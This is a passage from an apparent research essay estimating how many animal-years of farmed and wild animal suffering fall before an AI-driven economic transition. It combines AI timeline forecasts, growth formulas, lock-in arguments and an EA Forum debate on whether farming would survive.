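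Recent results favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. The expert panel's forecasts also look slow. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

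However, eighteen months is a short test, and a good record on benchmarks may not carry over to the economy. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that all had shortened their estimates and that none seemed especially reliable. Individual forecasts can also change a lot. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022. By early 2026 his median for the automated coder was late 2029, and it has since moved earlier again. An animal count based on any one of these dates would be out of date within months.

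### Where the three scenarios sit

The short scenario, a transition in 2031, fits the AI Futures dates if farms change three or four years after AI can do all white-collar work. It also fits the Metaculus median if farms change almost at once. The medium scenario, 2041, is close to 2039, the year by which the expert panel sees a 25% chance of AGI. It is also close to the late end of the Metaculus range plus five years. The long scenario, 2061, falls between the years by which the panel sees a 50% and a 75% chance.

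All three scenarios assume a transition this century, but the panel's answers imply a roughly one in five chance that none will come. The scenarios also leave out a transition before 2030, which some of the people quoted in November would consider quite likely.

### From a standing population to animal-years

If the number of animals stays at N, the T years before the transition contain NT animal-years. If the number grows, each year adds more animal-years than the one before.

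Suppose the population grows steadily at a rate g, so that t years from now it is N × e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. In a very short stretch of time dt, those animals live N × e^(gt) × dt animal-years. Adding up all the short stretches from now until the transition, which is what integration does, gives

interim amount = N(e^(gT) − 1)/g

When g is very small, e^(gT) is almost exactly 1 + gT, so the formula reduces to NT. The table below gives the results in multiples of N, so each unit is one year at today's population.

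| Growth rate | Short (5 years) | Medium (15 years) | Long (35 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 1% a year | 5.1 | 16.2 | 41.9 |
| 2% a year | 5.3 | 17.5 | 50.7 |

Growth of 2% a year adds only 5% to total animal-years over five years, but 45% over 35 years. For small rates, growth adds roughly N × g × T²/2 animal-years, where N is the current number of animals, g is the annual growth rate and T is the number of years until the transition, so doubling T quadruples the addition. The long scenario therefore depends far more on growth continuing after 2035, when the OECD and FAO projections behind these rates end.

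The next table applies the formula to today's animals, using the populations and growth rates from the previous section. "Land animals" means chickens, pigs, cattle, buffalo, sheep and goats. The table applies the chicken growth rate of 1% to all of them, since chickens are 86% of the total and using separate rates for the others would lower the long-timeline figure by less than 1%.

| Group | Alive today | Growth | Short: to 2031 | Medium: to 2041 | Long: to 2061 |
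|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 34 billion | 1% | 0.17 trillion | 0.54 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Farmed fish | 103 billion | 1.5% | 0.53 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| Farmed shrimps | 230 billion | 2% | 1.2 trillion | 4.0 trillion | 11.7 trillion |
| Wild vertebrates | 10¹⁵ | 0 | 5,000 trillion | 15,000 trillion | 35,000 trillion |

The tenfold uncertainty in the number of wild fish carries over to the wild vertebrate figures, which count years of life, good or bad, rather than suffering. The farmed fish figures are also uncertain, mostly because researchers don't know how many farmed fish are alive today. The long-timeline figure is 3.0 trillion animal-years if 65 billion are alive and 6.2 trillion if 135 billion are. Raising the growth rate to 2.7%, the fastest that recent data support, increases the long-timeline figure only to 6.0 trillion.

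Shrimps account for about two-thirds of the farmed animal-years in every scenario. The groups' totals are much closer when weighted by Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges, which estimate how much each species can feel relative to a human. The weighted total for chickens is slightly higher than for fish over five and fifteen years, but fish overtake chickens in the long scenario because fish numbers grow faster.

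Farmed insects could change all these totals. If their population stayed at today's 85 billion, they would add 0.4 trillion animal-years by 2031 and 3.0 trillion by 2061. If the industry doubled every five years, they would add about 4.3 trillion by 2041 and 78 trillion by 2061, which is more than four times the total for all other farmed animals. The industry may never double seven times in a row, but a decade of fast growth would make insects one of the largest groups in the count.

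### Weighting the scenarios

Someone who is unsure of the date can give each scenario a probability and average. The chances below are illustrative: 40% for the short scenario, 35% for the medium and 25% for the long. With no growth, the expected interim amount in years of the standing population is

(0.40 × 5) + (0.35 × 15) + (0.25 × 35) = 2 + 5.25 + 8.75 = 16

The long scenario is the least likely of the three but accounts for 8.75 of the 16 expected years (55%), while the short scenario, the most likely, accounts for 2 (13%). A 35-year wait contains seven times as many animal-years as a 5-year wait, so the short scenario contributes more than the long one only if it is more than seven times as likely. Someone who thinks the transition will probably come soon can therefore still expect most of the suffering before it to fall in the scenario where it comes late.

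Growth of 2% a year strengthens the effect, raising the expected amount to 20.9 years and the long scenario's share of it to 61%. With this growth, the weighted totals are about 0.6 trillion animal-years for farmed land animals, 2.0 trillion for farmed fish and 4.8 trillion for farmed shrimps.

A small chance of a very late transition also raises the expected interim a good deal. Suppose ten of the long scenario's 25 percentage points go to a world with no transition before 2100, 74 years away. Even if we stop counting then, the expected interim rises from 16 to about 20 years. Neither a single "most likely" date nor the median reflects this. For example, a person who gives the short scenario 60%, the medium 25% and the long 15% has a median of five years but an expected interim of 12.

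It doesn't follow that most of the suffering lies in distant years. The long scenario's 8.75 years include the time between now and 2031, which the other scenarios share. The 16 years can also be added up by calendar period, counting each year by the chance that the transition hasn't yet happened:

- The years to the end of 2031 come before the transition in every scenario, so they count in full and supply 5.
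- The ten years to the end of 2041 count at 60%, because the short scenario has dropped out, and supply 6.
- The twenty years to the end of 2061 count at 25% and supply 5.

So 11 of the 16 expected years, or 69%, fall before the end of 2041. Both ways of adding up are correct, but the first groups the suffering by the kind of future it belongs to and the second by when it happens.

The weights could reasonably be very different. Suppose each forecast date goes to the nearest scenario, so that dates before 2036 count as short, dates from 2036 to 2051 as medium, and anything later, including never, as long. The Metaculus forecast then gives the short scenario about 75%. If we split the remainder into 15% medium and 10% long, which is a guess, the expected interim is 9.5 years. The expert panel's answers fit weights of roughly 15%, 25% and 60%, which give 25.5 years, less than three times as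 long. Even with the Metaculus weights, the long scenario adds 3.5 years at 10% probability, almost as much as the 3.75 years the short scenario adds at 75%.

These conversions treat the arrival of powerful AI as if it were the transition, and for farm animals that is too early.

### The lag between AI and the farm

After AI makes a new food or farming method possible, companies still have to build factories and get regulatory approval, and shoppers have to buy the product. Farmers, who already have animals and barns, then have to respond to lower prices.

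Animals already alive or conceived account for the smaller part of the delay. In a steady herd with ages spread evenly, the average animal has half its life left. If farmers stopped breeding completely, the remaining animal-years would equal today's standing population multiplied by the sum of half a lifespan and the length of pregnancy or incubation. For broilers, killed at 38 days after three weeks of incubation, that is about six weeks of the present flock. For pigs, with roughly four months of pregnancy and six of growth, it is around seven months. For beef cattle, slaughtered at about 20 months after nine months of pregnancy, it is about a year and a half. These figures exclude breeding animals, which farmers could cull or keep.

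Sheds last much longer. A farmer who already has one has a reason to keep filling it as long as the price of meat covers feed, young animals, heat and labour, even if that price would never justify building a new one. The half-life rule also applies to buildings. If sheds last 25 years, their ages are evenly spread and nobody builds another, the animals kept in them before the last one closes add up to 12.5 years of today's population, more than twice the total for the short scenario.

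Tractors replaced horses about as slowly. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules at the peak in the mid-1910s, when tractors were beginning to spread, and still had about 3 million in 1960.

Barns could also empty much faster than this. If a cheap substitute pushed the price of chicken below the running cost of a shed, farmers would stop restocking within weeks, and a ban could have the same effect. AI could speed up factory construction too. Lifland, one of the AI Futures forecasters, expects AI eventually to automate hardware production and much of the wider economy. The few people who have forecast the economy after AGI expect slower change. On Metaculus, 35 forecasters put average world economic growth five years after AGI at 7.4% a year, roughly double the recent rate. At that rate the economy takes almost ten years to double, leaving plenty of time for old barns to keep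 operating alongside new technology.

Software that controls feeding, lighting or ventilation can go into an existing barn, so AI could change the lives of the animals inside well before it replaced the building. The delay would vary by type of change, and could be different for wild animals, since abandoned pasture takes decades to become forest.

The three scenario dates mark when conditions on farms change, so anyone who uses them in that sense doesn't need to adjust them. Anyone who takes a date from an AI forecast has to add the delay before those conditions change. The table uses an illustrative delay of five years, which is longer than it would take to use up the animals already bred but shorter than it would take for existing barns to wear out. It shows the resulting interim amount in years of today's population, with the increase in brackets.

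| Scenario | No growth | 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 to 10 (+100%) | 5.3 to 11.1 (+111%) |
| Medium | 15 to 20 (+33%) | 17.5 to 24.6 (+41%) |
| Long | 35 to 40 (+14%) | 50.7 to 61.3 (+21%) |
| Expected, at 40%, 35% and 25% | 16 to 21 (+31%) | 20.9 to 28.4 (+36%) |

If the number of farmed animals stays constant, the five-year delay adds 168 billion animal-years for land animals and 1.15 trillion for shrimps to every scenario. If the number grows, the delay adds more to the longer scenarios, because more animals are being farmed by then. For shrimps at 2% growth, it adds about 1.3 trillion animal-years to the short scenario and 2.4 trillion to the long one.

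The delay before farms respond to AI matters proportionally most, though, when AI comes soon. For someone who accepts the November forecasts from AI Futures Project, a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2029 rather than 2027 adds two years of the standing population to the interim, while farms taking ten years rather than one to respond adds nine years.

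## Would the transition end present trends, reset them or carry them on?

If AI becomes better than people at nearly all work, raising animals for food will probably stop making economic sense, though people might continue because they like to. Weaker AI would more likely leave farms in place and change how they run. Either way, the reforms advocates have won are less secure than farming itself, because most are promises by particular companies or laws of particular governments. All the probabilities people have given for these outcomes are personal judgements.

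### Four outcomes

Most of what writers on the subject expect fits one of four outcomes for farmed animals:

- **Ended.** People stop farming animals, or nearly stop, because something replaces the animals or because nobody is left to eat them.
- **Reset.** Farming continues with new companies, methods, species and rules, so the old trend no longer predicts how many animals there are or how they live.
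- **Carried on.** Numbers follow roughly the course they would have taken without AI.
- **Enlarged.** Farming grows far beyond that course, on Earth or on other planets.

The number of animals used and the reforms won for them might each persist through the transition without the other. New York passed an early anti-cruelty law in 1866, after Henry Bergh had campaigned against the beating of cart horses. Tractors and lorries later replaced most of the horses, but the law stayed. Conversely, a food company can drop its promise to buy cage-free eggs while buying as many eggs as before. Conditions could also improve without any reform surviving, if new technology made decent treatment cheap.

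The same four outcomes are possible for wild animals, but theirs may differ from that of farmed animals. A world that closed its farms could leave its forests and oceans as they are, or spread them to other planets.

### Why farmed animals might disappear

Dickens sees only two plausible futures. Either AI progress slows, because it meets a natural limit or because governments stop it, or superintelligent AI changes the world beyond recognition. He rules out a future in which transformative AI arrives and factory farms persist. He argues that AI working a hundred times faster than people could make 500 years' worth of discoveries in about five. By then it could build machines that copy themselves, and anyone who can do that can also grow meat from cells for less than it costs to raise an animal. Even if AI stopped at the level of a very able human, he expects that nearly everyone would lose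 their jobs and that today's political and economic order would probably end too.

He therefore objects to advocates who accept that AI will perfect cultivated meat (meat grown from cells) but expect the farm lobby to keep it off the market. He thinks nobody has explained why the politics of 2026 would still apply in such a world.

The argument depends on AI going well past human ability, and on factories and farms changing soon afterwards. A transition as deep as the agricultural or industrial revolution would not be enough by itself, since the first began animal farming and the second led to factory farms. Dickens argues that AI will go further. He thinks even the weakest AGI would amount to running huge numbers of copies of the world's best researchers, which would be a bigger change than any earlier invention.

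Dickens borrows an illustration from Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project, who imagines a person living through English history from 1520 to 2020 in what feels like five years. Kokotajlo uses it to show how disorienting fast change would be, but it doesn't clearly support the idea of a break in present trends for animals. The person would see working horses vanish within months and, soon afterwards, chickens move from farmyards into sheds holding tens of thousands.

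Vaintrob and West reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They expect animals to lose their economic value, as oxen did when tractors arrived and messenger pigeons did when the telegraph came. The technology that replaces farmed animals may be something nobody has thought of yet. People would then keep animals mainly out of sentiment, and they are more sentimental about wild nature than about broiler sheds. Vaintrob and West therefore suggest that work aimed at the transformed era should focus mostly on wild animals.

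The comparison with oxen fits some foods well and others poorly. Farmers wanted a pulled plough and didn't care what pulled it. Someone eating a chicken nugget is probably about as indifferent to where the protein came from, but a family that roasts a turkey every year may want a turkey. Vaintrob and West allow for this, and for new uses of animals that would look strange today, such as living bioreactors that make a valuable protein. People also raise animals as pets, to feed pets, for research, and for fur and other materials, and cheap cultivated meat would end few of those uses.

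### Why people might go on eating animals

The case for continuity began as a reply to *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, an essay in which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog warned that factory farms might survive the arrival of powerful AI. He guessed that there was an 80% chance of AI making cultivated meat work and, if it did, a 70% chance of cultivated meat displacing factory farms, which gives 56% overall. The reply accepted the 80% but lowered the 70% to about 40%, which gives about 32%. It defined success as cultivated meat, or another method that uses no sentient animals, supplying most of the world's meat. Both estimates assume that people much like us still exist.

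The lower figure is based on an argument about prices. Cultivated meat needs large factories, so it would become cheap only when AI and robots made machinery, buildings and materials cheap in general. By then the same robots would be building and running barns, and the same advances in biology would be producing healthier, faster-growing animals. *Transformative AI and Animals* goes a little further, suggesting that technology will probably make farming more efficient before it makes the substitutes cheaper.

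In the end, both cultivated and farmed meat would cost little more than their raw materials, such as maize and soya. Cultivated meat would still avoid the energy an animal spends on moving about and growing bones, but the saving varies by species. Farmed shrimps need less than two kilograms of feed for each kilogram they gain, which leaves little waste to remove, so cultivated shrimp might never be cheaper than farmed shrimp. Beef cattle waste far more feed, so cultivated beef is more likely to become cheaper than farmed beef.

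Once food is that cheap, small price differences stop mattering. A millionaire who could buy a year's supply of ordinary meat for $10 or cultivated meat for $10.25 would buy whichever they preferred. Only 13% of people now say they would prefer cultivated meat, and many are suspicious of any food that seems unnatural.

Wealth would also weaken the other side's economic case. If the choice costs nothing, even a faint dislike of slaughter would be enough to change what someone buys. The 13% also comes from people who have mostly never tasted the product. The 32% is not the chance that factory farming ends, because if substitutes supplied 60% of a market twice the present size, farms would still produce 80% as much meat as they do today.

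Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities reached a similar view in *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*. She describes a series of obstacles, including regulators, politics and consumers, all of which cultivated meat has to get past. A critic replied that it is hard to predict political resistance in a world where almost nobody has a job. McKay granted that most of her conclusions would not hold if superintelligence followed soon after AGI. Her argument therefore best fits a slow transition, in which AI can do laboratory work for years before it reshapes governments.

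A simpler argument for continuity was made in reply to Dickens, who had pointed out that nobody a thousand years ago could have imagined McDonald's, and predicted that a decade of superhuman AI would leave the world just as unrecognisable. The reply was that the population is replaced many times over in a thousand years but hardly at all in ten. If values change mainly because old people die and young people grow up differently, a fast transition would give people powerful new tools but leave their tastes unchanged. Medicine that greatly extended life might preserve those tastes for much longer.

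How much this matters depends on the date of the transition. With about 130 million births a year, roughly nine in ten of the people alive in 2031 are alive today, as are about four in five of those alive in 2041 and a little over half of those alive in 2061. The short scenario, in which technology has the least time to spread before the transition, is therefore the one in which the population of eaters changes least. Attitudes can also change within a generation. American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in 2021, too fast for generational turnover alone to explain. But people could come to support same-sex marriage without changing their own habits, such as what they eat.

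Even if present trends in animal numbers continued, their treatment might change. Farms treat animals badly largely because treating them well costs more. If AI made labour, buildings and veterinary care very cheap, the extra cost of more space or better health would shrink until governments or shoppers hardly noticed it. Farms today still refuse some improvements that cost almost nothing, so lower costs would help but would not guarantee better treatment.

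### Would a cage-free pledge survive to 2050?

Lewis Bollard, who directs farm animal welfare grants at Coefficient Giving, questioned Vaintrob and West's advice to count almost none of a reform's effects after the transition. He took their example, a McDonald's pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, and described six ways the world might look in 2050. The pledge still matters in three of them, which he thought were about as likely as the other three. Dickens disagreed and gave rough probabilities.

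| The world in 2050 | Does the pledge still matter? | Dickens's probability |
|---|---|---|
| No physical humans are left | No | 65% (50% everyone dies, 15% uploaded minds or similar) |
| People remain but eat very different food | No | 15% |
| People eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's | No | Low |
| Society changes radically but McDonald's survives | Yes | Low |
| AI matters about as much as the internet | Yes | About zero |
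| No AGI | Yes | 15% |

Dickens's stated figures add up to 95%, so the pledge survives in at most 20% of his futures, and nearly all of those are worlds without AGI. In the worlds with AGI, its chance of surviving is at most about 6%. This result comes from two of his judgements: a 50% chance that everyone dies, and near-certainty that AGI transforms whatever survives. Another participant in the exchange put more than 50% on AGI either taking more than ten years to have its effect or being less radical, which would make the pledge much more likely to survive.

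West replies that even without extinction, advocates shouldn't assume that the McDonald's pledge keeps its value, though he doesn't claim that the company would certainly drop it. Companies already use a 40% rise in egg prices to excuse abandoning cage-free promises, and the collapse of the economic order would be a better excuse. Even if McDonald's kept its word, in a world where restaurants could run without staff, someone would probably find a more profitable system than battery cages, possibly a crueller one, and the pledge would then forbid a practice that nobody wanted to use.

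The pledge might make little difference even in Bollard's fourth case, in which McDonald's survives a radical change. If customers became so rich that they no longer noticed the price of cage-free eggs, McDonald's might have switched to them without the campaign.

The companies themselves may also change. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), by the business scholar Clayton Christensen, explains how newcomers can overtake dominant firms when technology changes faster than those firms can adapt. Large meat companies have been hard to dislodge because entering the business takes so much capital. Rapid automation could give start-ups an opening, while barns, long contracts and habits would hold established firms back. Some advocates think this may be the only such opening industrial farming ever has. The newcomers would not have signed the old pledges. In this reset outcome, farms might hold as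 many hens as before while every pledge made about them lapses with the company that made it.

### Could farming or wild nature spread?

*Intergalactic Torture Chambers* takes its title from the worst case, in which people carry factory farming through the galaxy and keep it going for a trillion years. Matt Reardon, who writes about AI and effective altruism, thinks this scenario rests on a misunderstanding of what settling space would involve. He argues that anyone able to do it could get far more out of matter and energy than by making distant planets fit for meat-eating humans, so choosing to do that would take a pathological attachment to tradition. West similarly argues that a company that wanted to mine Venus would send robots, which don't eat meat.

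Those who expect present trends to continue reply that efficiency depends on what people want. People could already feed themselves more efficiently by eating soya directly, but most choose meat. This is a fair point about diets, but it's less convincing about space, because it requires large numbers of biological humans to move there and insist on live animals. Farming could also grow enormously on Earth, for example through richer consumers or a boom in farmed insects.

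Wild animals are more likely than farmed animals to be taken to other planets. People might seed planets with ecosystems because they value nature, or because living things help maintain air and soil. Even one planet stocked like Earth would add far more animals than live on all of today's farms, and it is unclear whether their lives would be good or bad on balance. Some advocates hope that superintelligent AI would help people reduce wild animal suffering, which present science cannot do. Others expect economic growth from the transition to destroy habitats and leave fewer wild animals.

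Bollard described both extremes in *What could AI mean for animals?* and accepted neither. Optimists expect better food technology and AI that reasons people into consistent concern for animals, while pessimists expect exported farms and today's attitudes made permanent. People's values have always changed, so the pessimists would need to explain how attitudes could become permanent.

### How lock-in could work

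Lock-in is a state in which values, laws or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. A cage-free law that lasts thirty years because nobody repeals it has persisted without being locked in, since the legislature could still repeal it at any time.

Vaintrob and West warn of lock-in through laws that keep animals in production after demand has gone. Their example is the US Department of Agriculture, which buys surplus farm products and so pays farmers for meat that shoppers don't want. The programme goes back to a 1935 law, passed in response to the Depression, that sets aside 30% of customs receipts for farm support, and it has lasted some ninety years. If AI systems administered such purchases automatically, farms could in principle continue after people had stopped eating meat. Farm lobbies would have a reason to ask for this just when their industry was failing, much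 as American dockers' unions won pay for members whose work machines had taken over. A treaty stating that "historical practices must be allowed to continue" could also protect livestock farming, or wild nature in its present state, without anyone intending harm. Vaintrob and West expect many such policies to be short-lived, though some might last.

Such laws would still need somebody to enforce them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AI might remove the usual limits on enforcement. Past rulers failed to fix their values for good because they died, because their successors read the founding texts differently, because officials disobeyed, or because rivals overthrew them. An institution run by advanced AI could get round each of these problems:

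- It could store its aims digitally in many copies and correct any errors, so the aims would not drift.
- It could keep AI systems that understood what the founders meant and consult them whenever a new case arose.
- It could use AI instead of human officials, who might change their minds or refuse orders.
- It could hold off rivals if most of the world's economic and military power had agreed to set it up and defend it.

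Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their conclusion is about feasibility, and leaves open how likely the great powers are to agree to create such an institution and whether the aims they chose would include animals.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes further routes to lock-in. People who lived indefinitely could hold on to power, and people able to redesign their own minds could make their present convictions permanent. Whoever first settled a distant region of space might also be able to defend it against anyone else. None of these routes needs a world government, so they make lock-in easier to imagine than the first account does. They would have a lasting effect on animals only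 if someone with power cared how animals were treated, or locked in a system that harmed them by accident.

Values in AI systems could also persist through inertia. Developers may train new models on text written by older ones, or reuse their earlier written principles, and so carry today's view of animals forward. Vaintrob and West think these links are fragile, since future systems may be trained quite differently. They also doubt that values alone would determine how animals are treated. Many farmers today dislike cruelty, but competition makes cruelty-free farms hard to run, and competition between AI systems might also make it hard for them to act on their values.

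Locking in well-intentioned values could also go wrong. West points to the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which holds that no being should have its genetic structure modified in ways that threaten its health or integrity. Read strictly, that could forbid breeding farmed animals to feel less pain. Anyone who wants to build permanent animal protections into powerful AI therefore has to consider the good changes those protections might prevent as well as the bad ones.

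### How long laws have lasted

The best evidence on how long policies last comes from American referendums. Zach Groff's *Persistence in Policy* (2023) compares measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed. The two groups had almost the same support, so the comparison separates the effect of passing from the effect of being popular. Groff found that narrowly passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later by roughly 40 percentage points. The effect lasted largely because voters and politicians moved on to other subjects.

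The American laws that lasted a century survived two world wars and great technological change, including electrification, the car and the mechanisation of farming. But the states and their legislatures survived too, so the results are weak evidence about a transition that replaces the government itself, which is the case Vaintrob and West have in mind.

Inattention also gives laws little protection if AI can quickly read all of them and draft repeals. Even without AI, an industry with money at stake may keep track of a law for decades. California voters banned the sale of eggs from caged hens in 2018 by a wide margin, and members of Congress have since tried to pass national legislation that would override such rules. Company pledges are weaker than laws because a company can drop one without anyone else's approval.

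A law can also remain in force without having any effect. By Groff's measure, a ban on cages would count as persisting even if all eggs were made by fermentation. For animals, the evidence is most useful if AI changes the economy a good deal but leaves governments and farms recognisable. In that case, a law passed today could still be protecting hens decades later, unless someone powerful wanted it repealed.

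### The EA Forum's debate

In March 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people involved in effective altruism, spent a week on a closely related question. Members used a sliding scale to vote on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals", and wrote 18 posts about it. Toby Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals*, let voters decide what counted as AGI and as going well. The final votes were widely spread. One participant, Steven Rouk, saw a small majority disagreeing, with one cluster of votes at "mostly disagree", another at "slightly agree", and few at "mostly agree".

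Three contributors reached quite different answers:

- Aidan Kankyoku thought it about 70% likely that AGI would go well for animals if it went well for people, but he didn't think those odds good enough to stop working on animals specifically.
- Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, put the chance at about 30%. He was thinking mainly of wild animals, and he expects that an AGI which goes well for people would probably hold something close to present human values.
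- Jim Buhler voted 0%, which looks like the gloomiest view but isn't. He meant that nobody has good grounds for believing the statement, and he doesn't think people should believe the opposite either. The considerations on each side seem to him too many and too poorly understood to add up.

Kankyoku's 70% and Eckerström Liedholm's 30% may conflict less than they appear to. Cheap meat substitutes could end animal farming while people still admired nature, where most animals die young. That would be a success to someone thinking mainly of hens, but might seem like hardly any change to someone thinking mainly of wild fish.

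Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, pointed out that the statement could also be read in two ways. The first is that whatever makes AGI go well for people would also help animals. He doubted this because he expects developers to train AI on the values that people held in 2025. The second is that worlds in which people do well tend to be worlds in which animals do well too. He found this easier to believe, since such worlds would probably be rich, technologically advanced and less dependent on farms. He voted near the middle.

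Voters also used different points of comparison. One compared animals' prospects with extinction, which makes almost any tolerable life a success, while others compared them with animals' lives today. Buhler objected to crediting good AI with the end of farming, because AI that wiped out humanity would end it too. An earlier version of the statement included "probably", defined as a 70% chance. Dickens, who put the chance at about 70%, wondered whether that meant he should vote in the exact middle.

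The participants were forum users who chose to vote, so the result isn't a survey of experts in AI, farming or ecology, or of the public. Many of the doubters argued that economic and technological progress has so far made people richer while putting far more animals into worse conditions. Erich Grunewald accepted this but expected the trend to reverse. He thinks meat has little room left to become cheaper or tastier while its substitutes still have plenty, so technology will eventually make it easy for people to act on the concern they already have for animals.

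## What share of all animal suffering falls before the transition?

The share before the transition could be anywhere from 100% to a tiny fraction of 1%, depending mostly on how long animal suffering continues afterwards. If there is a 10% chance that farming survives the transition at today's scale for another thousand years, about 13% of expected future farmed-animal suffering falls before a transition in 2041. No published model seems to calculate this share, so the calculations below are new, and their inputs are illustrations rather than forecasts.

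### Four worlds after the transition

The simplest unit is the amount animals suffer in one year at today's numbers and conditions. If these stay the same, the total before the transition is 5, 15 or 35 units, depending on when the transition happens.

If no animals remain after the transition, 100% of animal suffering falls before it on any timeline, though the total amount still depends on the date. Human extinction alone would not lead to this outcome, because wild animals could outlive people.

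If farming ends but wild animals remain, 100% of farmed animal suffering still falls before the transition. The share for farmed and wild animals together is very small, because wild vertebrates outnumber farmed land animals, fish and shrimps by about 2,700 to one. If wild vertebrates live as they do now for another thousand years, this combined share is 0.5%, 1.5% or 3.4% on the short, medium and long timelines.

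Those figures assume that a year of a small fish's life contains as much suffering as a year in a broiler shed, which few people believe. But on the medium timeline, the interim amount reaches half the total only if an average year of wild life contains about 1/180,000 as much suffering as a year on a farm. For anyone who thinks wild lives are neutral on balance, the interim share goes back to 100%.

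If farming continues at today's scale, the share of suffering before the transition depends on how long farming lasts afterward. On the three timelines, the share is 5%, 13% and 26% if farming lasts another century, and 0.5%, 1.5% and 3.4% if it lasts another thousand years. If people also take animals to other planets, the amount of suffering per year after the transition rises too. The table assumes that every state after the transition lasts a thousand years and that spreading beyond Earth means a hundred times today's farmed animal suffering.

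| After the transition | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No animals remain | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Farming ends, counting farmed animals only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Farming ends, counting wild vertebrates too | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Farming goes on at today's scale | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Farmed animals spread beyond Earth | 0.005% | 0.015% | 0.035% |

### Combining the possibilities

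Since nobody knows which of these worlds will follow, an estimate has to mix them. Let p be the chance that suffering persists past the transition, m its level compared with today's, and L the number of years it lasts. The expected later amount is p × m × L years of today's suffering. If the transition is T years away and nothing grows in the meantime,

interim share = T / (T + pmL)

With p = 10%, m = 1 and L = 1,000, the expected later amount is 100 years. The interim share is then 5/105, 15/115 or 35/135, which comes to 5%, 13% or 26%. A certain further century of farming gives exactly the same figures, because the formula treats a 10% chance of a thousand years as equal to a sure hundred. Changing only L gives this:

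| Years that suffering lasts (p = 10%, m = 1) | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 60% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 13% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.35% |

The 10% is a round number chosen for the calculation, because published guesses about whether farming would survive vary widely. The level m combines the number of animals and how much each one suffers. If farms held three times as many animals and each suffered a tenth as much, m would be 0.3 and the medium share would rise from 13% to 33%.

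Growth in animal numbers before the transition affects the share less than it affects the count of animal-years. At 2% growth a year, the medium interim amount rises from 15 years to 17.5. But farms would then hold 35% more animals at the transition, and if the number stayed at that level, m would be 1.35 and the share would fall slightly, to about 11.5%.

Someone unsure of the date can replace T with its expected value. With the earlier weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, the expected value is 16 years and the share is 14%. This works only if p, m and L don't depend on the date, but they might. A quick transition would leave mostly the same people eating the same food, so farming could be more likely to survive it. If p were 20% on the short timeline, 10% on the medium and 5% on the long, the expected later amount would be 127.5 years and the share 11%.

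### Which inputs matter most

T affects the share less than the other inputs do, although forecasters argue about it most. T varies only sevenfold across the three scenarios, while reasonable guesses about m and L differ by factors of thousands. The next table starts from the medium case, where the share is 13%, and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | From | To | Interim share goes from | To |
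|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years to the transition (T) | 35 | 5 | 26% | 5% |
| Chance that suffering persists (p) | 1% | 50% | 60% | 3% |
| Level of later suffering (m) | 0.1 | 100 | 60% | 0.15% |
| Years that it lasts (L) | 100 | 100,000 | 60% | 0.15% |

A tenfold change in p, m or L has the same effect, because the formula uses only their product. The interim amount is larger than the later amount when pmL is less than T. If farming would continue for a thousand years after the transition at today's level, p must be below 0.5% on the short timeline, 1.5% on the medium and 3.5% on the long. Anyone who expects most remaining farm suffering to fall before 2041 must therefore be nearly sure that farming will end with the transition, or think that it would not last long afterwards.

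Using single values for p, m and L can also hide an unlikely future that accounts for most of the expected suffering. Suppose the 10% chance of persistence divides into a 9% chance of farming at today's scale and a 1% chance of farming at a hundred times that scale, each lasting a thousand years. The expected later amount becomes 90 + 1,000 = 1,090 years, and the medium share drops from 13% to 1.4%. It is therefore better to calculate each future separately and then add the results.

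### Why two honest summaries disagree

The share of animal suffering that falls before the transition can be calculated in two ways. In the medium case, averaging the share across possible outcomes gives about 90%, while dividing expected suffering before the transition by expected total suffering gives about 13%. Suppose there are ten equally likely worlds, each with a transition in 2041. In nine, farming ends then, so the share is 100%. In the tenth, farming lasts another thousand years, so the share is 1.5%. The ten shares average about 90%, but the tenth world contains most of the total suffering, so only about 13% of the total across all ten falls before the transition.

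The other way is to add up the suffering across all ten worlds before taking a share. Together they contain 10 × 15 = 150 years of suffering before the transition, and the tenth world contains another 1,000 years afterwards. So 150 of the 1,150 years, or 13%, come before the transition.

The 90% figure describes how things will probably turn out. It is the average share of suffering that falls before 2041, with each of these worlds given equal weight. But it is little more than the chance that farming ends, and it doesn't reflect how bad the remaining world is. If farming lasted a million years in the tenth world instead of a thousand, the average share would still be 90%.

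The 13% is the share of expected suffering that falls before the transition, and it would drop to 0.015% if farming lasted a million years. This is the figure to use when comparing equal proportional cuts. Cutting the interim suffering by 1% prevents 0.15 years of suffering at today's level, while cutting whatever follows by 1% prevents one year in expectation.

### How long would the later state last?

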